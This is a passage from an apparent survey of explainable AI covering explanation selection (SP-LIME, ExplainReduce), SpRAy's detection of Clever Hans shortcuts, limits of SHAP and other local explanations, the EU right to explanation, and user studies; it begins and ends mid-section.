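In a further experiment, people repaired the original classifier by marking words to delete. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person's deletions. Five new people then worked on each of these ten classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants had never seen them, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random picks.

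Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, people removed about 200 words along each path from the first round to the last, compared with 157 with random picks. Some of the advantage may come from deleting more words, but the method is meant to show people more of the suspicious words.

### Selecting explanations by their predictions

The problem with age arises because submodular pick looks only at which features an explanation contains. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, select explanations by what they predict. They noticed that a surrogate fitted to one case often works almost as well for many others, so most of a large collection is redundant. Their method applies every local surrogate $g_i$ to every case $x_j$ and measures its error against the black-box model's output. The coverage of a set $S$ of surrogates is the share of cases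 for which at least one of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{j:\min_{i\in S}\ell\big(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\big)\le\varepsilon\Big\}\Big|$$

In the credit example, a surrogate whose prediction rises with age might cover the 70 younger applicants. Adding one whose prediction falls with age would raise coverage from 70 to 100 percent and show the reader both directions. Greedy search again guarantees at least 63 percent of the best coverage. Another version of the method minimises the average error, and a third balances error against coverage.

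In tests on regression and classification data, five surrogates were often as accurate on new cases as a full set of 500. In one test, the researchers reduced 500 explanations of a particle-physics classifier to four. The classifier distinguishes sprays of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The four surrogates agreed with physical theory, for instance in treating wider sprays as more typical of gluons.

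On census data about income, the balanced version matched or beat SP-LIME in both error and coverage. A single linear model for the whole dataset was accurate within the tolerance for only about 60 percent of cases, but it had a lower error on new cases than even the full set of local surrogates. The surrogates may have done worse partly because each new case uses the surrogate of its nearest training case, which can be the wrong one.

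A person reading the five surrogates faces the same difficulty. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores where in the data each surrogate applies, so the cases that share a surrogate may not form a region that anyone could describe. MUSE's two-level rules are more useful here because they include the conditions under which they apply. Rare behaviour also remains a problem, since a surrogate needed for only 1 percent of cases adds at most one percentage point of coverage.

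### Clustering explanations

One can also sort all the explanations into groups and look at each group, instead of picking a few explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues do this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions.

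SpRAy starts from heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces these heatmaps by working backwards through the model, dividing the output among the parts of each layer in proportion to what each part contributed. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each one to those most similar to it. It then uses spectral clustering to look for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

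The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue close to zero. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the jump after the fourth suggests four groups. A person then inspects the groups and decides whether each reflects a sensible way of classifying.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses almost as well as a neural network (average precision of 80.5 against 81.6). SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the class "horse". One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in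 wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. These edits are much better evidence than the heatmaps, because they show directly that the tag changes the classifier's output.

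The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, but SpRAy also revealed something they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue borders, and one group of heatmaps highlighted those borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

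Averaging the heatmaps also exposed the tag, because the tag tends to appear in the same corner. For the neural network, the average mostly highlighted the centre of the picture, since horses vary in shape and position. Averaging can therefore reveal a shortcut in a fixed place but will blur one whose position varies between pictures.

### How well clustering works on other data

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy by plotting each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional map, where people can look for groups themselves. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar interactive tool for local explanations in general. It shows clusters of explanations as "subpopulations", a level of detail between a single case and an average over the whole dataset. The paper's user evaluation suggests that this helps people come up with more ideas about a model. That is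 useful at the start of an investigation, but it doesn't show that the ideas are right.

In a harder test, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort the images in nine versions of five datasets by a known shortcut (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). Most versions had 1,000 images, of which only 10 or 20 broke the spurious correlation. SpRAy gave usable results for five of the nine versions, but the results were consistently accurate only for simple synthetic squares. In photographs of smiling faces, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, only 20 percent of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

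Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps after trying many settings. They knew which groups they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would get the same results.

Some of SpRAy's failures to group images by the expected feature may have revealed other features that the models used. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, instead of by each hospital's colour tint. It also often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the black bar or background colour and didn't test whether the models relied on them, but an auditor would want to know about both features.

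### Dependences that a selection misses

A selection of explanations can reveal that a model depends on something, and an edit such as removing the tag can confirm it. But the selection can't show that the model depends on nothing else. If a shortcut affects 1 percent of cases, ten randomly chosen explanations will include no affected case about 90 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that to 5 percent. Submodular pick and clustering can do better than random selection when the shortcut has its own column or produces distinctive heatmaps. Neither helps much when the shortcut isn't visible, as with the compression marks in the bird photographs.

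### When a low average SHAP value is enough to discard a feature

Researchers in many sciences use local explanations to judge which features a model ignores. They average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether a low average means that the model doesn't depend on the feature. They studied the common version of SHAP, which replaces missing features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the values of the features still present.

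Their answer is no, even if the SHAP value is exactly zero for every case in the data. Their counterexample uses data points on a ring, but a smaller example shows the same problem. Suppose a credit model uses employment and age, and the data contains three equally common groups: full-time workers under 65, part-time workers under 65, and retired people 65 or over. The table shows the model's scores and the SHAP values for employment.

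| Employment | Age | In the data? | Score | SHAP value, original data | SHAP value, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | Under 65 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Part-time | Under 65 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Retired | 65 or over | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Retired | Under 65 | No | 0 | Not calculated | −0.22 |
| Full-time | 65 or over | No | −3 | Not calculated | −1.56 |
| Part-time | 65 or over | No | 2 | Not calculated | 1.44 |

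Under the age of 65, employment alone determines whether the score is 1 or 0, but its SHAP value is zero for everyone in the data. For a full-time worker under 65, adding employment before age lowers the expected score from 1/3 to −1/3, because SHAP also evaluates the combination of full-time work and an age of 65 or over, which scores −3. Adding employment after age raises the score from 1/3 to 1, which cancels the decrease from the other order.

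The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that every combination of employment and age can occur. The average absolute SHAP value for employment then rises from 0 to 0.44. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, including those in the original data.

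In the proof, the researchers write the SHAP value as the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, one with the feature known and one without it. The second average can't depend on the feature, so if the difference is always zero, the first can't either. The researchers show that this is possible only if the model itself ignores the feature.

In practice, averages are small rather than zero. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose the average absolute SHAP value of a feature on shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

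$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]<d^2\epsilon$$

where the average is over the shuffled data. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra error term for the limited sample. It holds even if Kernel SHAP estimates the true SHAP values badly.

The bound is loose. A constant output of 0.5 uses no features and is never more than 0.5 away from the model's output, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. With 20 features, the bound improves on this only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0006. The error is also an average over shuffled rows, so it could be much larger on real cases if real combinations of feature values are rare among those rows.

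Shuffling can also make someone keep an unnecessary feature. If the words A and B always occur together, a model that requires both could drop A without changing its output on any real text. But shuffling separates the two words, so A gets a SHAP value above zero and is kept.

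## What explanations of single decisions imply about other decisions

Suppose a credit model refuses an applicant with an income of 18,000, and the lender explains that the model would have approved the same application with an income of 25,000. The applicant will probably assume that 26,000 would also be enough, and that the model refuses most other people who earn 18,000. Both assumptions concern inputs that the explanation doesn't cover. According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, whether an explanation of one decision supports any firm conclusion about others depends mostly on what the recipient already knows about the model.

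### What an explanation rules out

The recipient's knowledge takes the form of a class $\mathcal F$, which contains every model they consider possible. The output $f(x_0)$ narrows this class to the models that give the same output for the input $x_0$. The explanation $E(f,x_0)$ narrows it further, to the models that would also get the same explanation:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

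If the applicant knows that the model uses only income and approves everyone above some threshold, the refusal at 18,000 still leaves both outputs possible for someone who earns 40,000. The approval at 25,000 shows that the threshold is below 25,000, so the model must approve that person. But if the model could be any function of income, it could still approve or refuse someone who earns 40,000, or even 26,000.

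To make this comparison general, Günther and colleagues draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and consider every combination of predictions that each set of models could give for them. They write these combinations as $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S$ and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S$. An explanation is informative if, for some samples, it rules out combinations that the output alone left possible:

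$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative about other decisions. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at an income of 18,000 shows that the tree has no split at exactly 18,000, which excludes some trees. But moving an excluded tree's split a fraction of a cent lower gives a tree that isn't excluded and would almost certainly make the same predictions for everyone in the sample, so the gradient is uninformative about those predictions.

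This standard is also stricter than faithfulness, because an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. The standard is very lenient in another respect, since an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the predictions only in a tiny region around the input. A negative result is therefore much more significant than a positive one.

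### A straight line with and without wiggles

Suppose a model has one feature, and the recipient knows that the model is linear. At $x=2$ its output is 5 and its gradient is 3. Only one line fits, $f(x)=5+3(x-2)$, so the output at $x=4$ must be 11. Without the gradient, the line could have any slope, so the output at $x=4$ could be any number. The same reasoning works with many features, because the gradient contains a slope for each.

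Now suppose the recipient knows only that the model is smooth and stays within 0.02 of some straight line. One such model is

$$f(x)=5+3(x-2)+0.01\sin\big(1000(x-2)\big)$$

The function with the wiggle added never differs from the original line by more than 0.01, and its output at 2 is still 5. Its gradient at 2 is 3 + 10 = 13. If the wiggle has the opposite sign, the gradient is −7, although the output still rises by about 3 for each unit of $x$. Anyone who used the gradient at 2 to predict the output at 4 would get 31 in the first case and −9 in the second, but the actual output is about 11 in both.

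Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for this class. Given any model $g$ with the right output at $x_0$ and any finite sample of other inputs, we can draw a ball around $x_0$ small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs. Inside the ball, we change $g$ so that it has the explained model's gradient at $x_0$, and we join the two parts smoothly at the edge. The new model fits the explanation and keeps $g$'s predictions on the whole sample, so the gradient rules out no combination of predictions.

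The proof works because a gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of the input, so the proof doesn't apply to a LIME surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an input, real or artificial, for which the model gives a different output, such as the application with an income of 25,000.

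| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both their steepness and how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
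| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limit on their steepness, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. One version of SHAP draws missing features from the data regardless of the other features. Its values depend on the average output over all the data and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$, so the predictions on a sample can change without changing the SHAP values.

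Suppose the sample contains four other applicants, and a tree gives each of them a score of 0. Someone can raise the score to 1 in a small box around each applicant, where each box contains 0.1 percent of all inputs and none that share a value with $x_0$. The average output rises by 0.004. Lowering the score by 0.02 in a separate region that contains 20 percent of inputs restores the average. The SHAP values at $x_0$ are then exactly the same as before, although all four predictions have changed. A tree with enough leaves can represent these changes.

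SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature functions, if each function can be a tree of any depth. In such models, a SHAP value equals the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But knowing what an age of 40 contributes doesn't determine what an age of 41 contributes.

When a tree's depth is limited, explaining one decision can rule out some combinations of other decisions, because the tree has a limited number of leaves. Suppose a tree uses only age and has two levels of splits, so it has at most four leaves. If it refuses an applicant aged 40, it could still approve one aged 42, refuse one aged 44 and approve one aged 46, which would take all four leaves. But if a counterfactual shows that it approves at age 38, this pattern would take five leaves, so it is impossible.

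That is very weak information. With ten levels of splits, the tree could have 1,024 leaves, and a counterfactual would not rule out any pattern of decisions among fewer than 1,023 other applicants. Under the theorem, the counterfactual still counts as informative. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation, and they leave to future work the question of how much information an explanation carries.

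### Guarantees that make an explanation informative

An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 marks out a region where the output is always the same. With a precision of 0.95, the exceptions could lie anywhere in the region, including at any of the sampled inputs. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest also identifies a region where the output is always the same. If a model that uses only income refuses someone earning 18,000, and the nearest income with a different output is 25,000, the model must refuse everyone earning between 11,000 and 25,000.

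Both guarantees are hard to obtain for a black-box model. An anchor's precision is estimated from perturbations, and even if 1,000 perturbations all get the same output, up to about 0.3 percent of the region could still be exceptions. Practical methods for finding counterfactuals use heuristic searches, which can't show that no closer counterfactual exists. A search that changes one feature at a time can't show this either, even if it finds the smallest such change, because it covers only inputs that match the original in every other feature.

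A gradient becomes informative if it is guaranteed to be locally stable, meaning that it changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within a radius $r$. Suppose the output at $x_0$ is 5, the gradient is 3, $\delta$ is 2 and $r$ is 0.5. At $x_0+0.5$, the straight-line prediction is 6.5 and the error is at most $\tfrac{\delta}{2}r^2=0.25$, so the output must be between 6.25 and 6.75. This guarantee seems more useful to a recipient than a general limit on the model's complexity, because it shows how far from $x_0$ the explanation applies and how wrong it could be.

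### Why more explanations don't settle the matter

Methods such as SP-LIME use a collection of local explanations to describe a whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that wherever the table lists an explanation as uninformative, any finite number of such explanations is also uninformative, because a model can satisfy each one through its behaviour on an arbitrarily small part of the input space. After a thousand explanations, an unrestricted model could still give any combination of outputs on the next thousand inputs.

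Explanations of single decisions can't prove a claim about the whole model, such as that its score always rises with income, without further information about the model. All the explanations could be consistent with the claim, and the claim could still be false for inputs they don't cover.

For anchors, the theorem requires that the rules don't overlap. Suppose one rule covers 10 percent of all inputs with a precision of 0.90, so its exceptions make up 1 percent of all inputs. A broader rule with the same output covers these inputs and another 10 percent, with a precision of 0.95. Its exceptions also make up 1 percent of all inputs, so they must be the same ones. The two anchors together therefore imply that the model gives this output for every input in the additional 10 percent, although neither anchor has perfect precision.

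The theorem is consistent with the proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that a feature can be safe to discard if its average SHAP value is low enough. That proof uses the average over the entire shuffled distribution. A finite set of explanations can only estimate this average, so someone who relies on the estimate accepts a small chance of error.

### How far these results reach

Under the definition of informativeness, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty, though most people would accept less. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95 and five random applicants match it, the chance that all five are exceptions is $0.05^5$, or about one in three million. The anchor still counts as uninformative because that outcome is possible. Günther and colleagues suggest extending their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability, and anchors would then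 probably count as informative.

The classes also include models that training may never produce. A tree that treats four strangers differently by means of tiny boxes around them counts as much as an ordinary tree. But real models can be irregular too. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose output changes back very close to a counterfactual, and small alterations to handwritten digits made the network that Papernot and McDaniel tested misclassify them. A recipient therefore needs some evidence to assume that a model behaves smoothly.

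The theorems concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research. Most of the proofs also assume continuous features, whereas features such as age in years and type of employment are discrete. They prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid, provided that the data covers the whole grid. If two features are always equal, the data covers only the grid's diagonal, and SHAP can again be uninformative because it also depends on combinations of feature values that never occur.

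The positive results are of limited help because the recipient has to know that the model is simple. If a lender can reveal that its model is a tree with four levels of splits, it could also publish the tree, which has at most 16 leaves. The paper starts from a similar informal conjecture, that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple.

Günther and colleagues still consider local explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. This fits the cases in which an explanation suggested a shortcut, such as the source tag on horse photographs, and researchers then confirmed it by editing the input. Local explanations become a problem in high-risk uses, where recipients expect to be able to rely on them. Better presentation can't solve this problem, because it can't add information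 that the explanation lacks. The results apply even if the provider is trying to help.

### Guessing the effect of a feature from its score

People often take a positive SHAP value for income to mean that a higher income would raise the model's output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine this kind of conclusion. They imagine a user who sees only the feature scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near one input, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls.

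Specificity is the probability of choosing "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing "falls" when it does fall, each for the model on which the user does worst. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing "rises" gives 1 and 0, so guesses always add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of using the scores can guarantee more than this:

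$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if it is additive, like Kernel SHAP, and uses the average output as the base value. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

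A model whose only feature is income shows why these properties don't help. Suppose its output for an applicant is 0.6 and its average output is 0.4. Any complete method must give income a score of +0.2, whether the output rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's current level. The score measures the difference between the applicant's output and the average, but the user wants to know how a small change in the applicant's income would affect the output.

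The theorem assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks can do. It also assumes that the method's baseline data include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the scores then give the correct direction.

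This theorem, like the results on informativeness, concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n-x$ with random $a$, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested 20 inputs per network. To find a feature's true effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the output.

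SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, both at predicting the direction of an effect and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about explanations based on larger patches. The tabular results, however, are direct evidence against a common way of interpreting SHAP values.

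Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. Gradients can still be uninformative about sampled inputs, because the recipient doesn't know how small the changes have to be.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of a feature, and a user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. According to their formula, $n$ random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least

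$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times0.01}{1\times0.05}\right)^n$$

Five queries are enough for a probability of 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and with ten features it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a probability above 90 percent.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated. It also shows that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring each feature separately fails. Separate scores have the same difficulty with the rule "A and B."

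### The right to an explanation in EU law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), some people have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision, in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified what this phrase means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. A commentary on the case, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that her credit score was actually good.

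According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

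Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for credit assessment. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In a legal commentary, AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

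Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so its date hasn't changed. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until that rule applies.

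A list of SHAP values would be a poor answer to the court's suggestion, because it doesn't show how a change in the data would alter the result. A counterfactual shows this, but only for one altered application. The lender can query its own model, so it could also test a range of changes. It might report that, with everything else unchanged, the model refused at every income tested up to 24,000 and approved at every income tested from 25,000 to 60,000.

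For an unrestricted model, this statement would still be uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense, because a random applicant almost never matches this one in everything except income. But someone deciding whether to reapply needs exactly this information. Informativeness seems necessary only for conclusions about other people's applications. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs such conclusions, and would have to see how the model treats other applicants as well as an explanation of their own refusal.

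## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

An informative explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it, and an uninformative one can still persuade them. Some experiments record which explanations people prefer or how much they trust a model. Others test whether people can predict the model's outputs or make better decisions. Explanations that do well on one of these measures often do worse on another.

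### Spotting a classifier that relies on snow

In the best-known experiment on spurious correlations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on eight and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned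 snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but the same people answered twice and, as in the newsgroup experiments with SP-LIME, there was no group without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow by looking at the photographs again, and the repeated questions may have made them suspect that something was wrong. Everyone saw a bad classifier, so lower trust was always the right response, and an explanation that made people distrust every model would have done equally well. Snow is also easy to see and name, and 12 students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation.

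*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports a similar experiment with a control group. Participants studied a biased classifier's outputs on photographs of wolves and huskies, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs on new photographs. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so recognizing the animal was not enough to predict its output. Participants who saw any of three kinds of heatmap (Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad) predicted significantly better than those who saw none.

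Another group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which includes the same study, these people made worse predictions than those without heatmaps, so the real heatmaps did more than make people look carefully. But when the task was to understand a classifier's errors on ImageNet, no heatmap method beat the control group.

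### Looking for an unknown flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people who didn't know what to look for. The researchers trained flawed models by adding a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to images of other classes made the model assign more than 85 percent of them to the class trained with the signal.

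In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One of two groups was warned about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, influential training examples, or concept scores from TCAV. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept, which a user defines by collecting images that show it. The method finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates these images from others, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score.

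| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, participants did not clearly reject the flawed model. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed model.

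Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the flaw is unknown. The heatmaps did slightly better than this conclusion suggests, because the flawed model's median was a point below the sound model's in both groups. TCAV works only if someone suspects the right concept, because its scores for other concepts didn't reveal the problem.

The researchers also tested the explanations without participants. They compared heatmaps of hand X-rays with an ideal heatmap that marks only the spurious signal, scoring identical heatmaps as 1. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the signal was the tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 when it was the blur. Heatmaps of a model that did not rely on the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on X-rays with a tag. A highlighted tag can therefore be a false alarm, which is another reason to edit the image and check whether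 the output changes.

Influential examples revealed the signal only if the query image contained it too, in which case more of the highest-ranked training images had it. But someone who doesn't suspect a hospital tag has no reason to choose an X-ray with one as the query.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. Its evidence comes from an automatic score for comparing explanations, so it shows at most that the explanations contain information about these correlations, which people may still overlook.

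### Predicting the model's output

People who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. Asking them to predict its output is a more direct test of understanding than the MMD-critic pilot, which involved no classifier. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, giving 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000.

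In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and its output, and predicted the output for an altered copy of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The models were right on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true label every time.

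The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to the decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
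| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on the income data and the prototypes' change on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The margins of error are also around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but no participants repeated the tests without seeing explanations, so practice could have contributed. Its effect was probably small, since several groups hardly improved. The prototypes came from a separate network that classifies each input by its nearest prototype, so they were not post-hoc explanations of an existing model.

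An anchor doesn't show what the model will do when the anchor is absent. For example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and people couldn't use it to predict that the output would change to negative. LIME gave small weights to three of the words that had changed, which wrongly suggested that they didn't matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw explanations of this review.

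Prior beliefs can distort tests in which people predict a model's output. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that a model is easier to predict when it does what people expect, so researchers who ignore this can draw the wrong conclusion about which explanation method is best. Hase and Bansal reduce the problem by using equal numbers of inputs that the model gets right and wrong, so people who always expect the model to be right will be wrong half the time.

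### Judging whether an output is correct

Someone who uses a model's advice needs to know when to reject it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 non-experts to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap or the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in one of the network's hidden layers. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks the main object in a photograph without using the classifier.

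A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had ordinary errors. The last third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to cause errors.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
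| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

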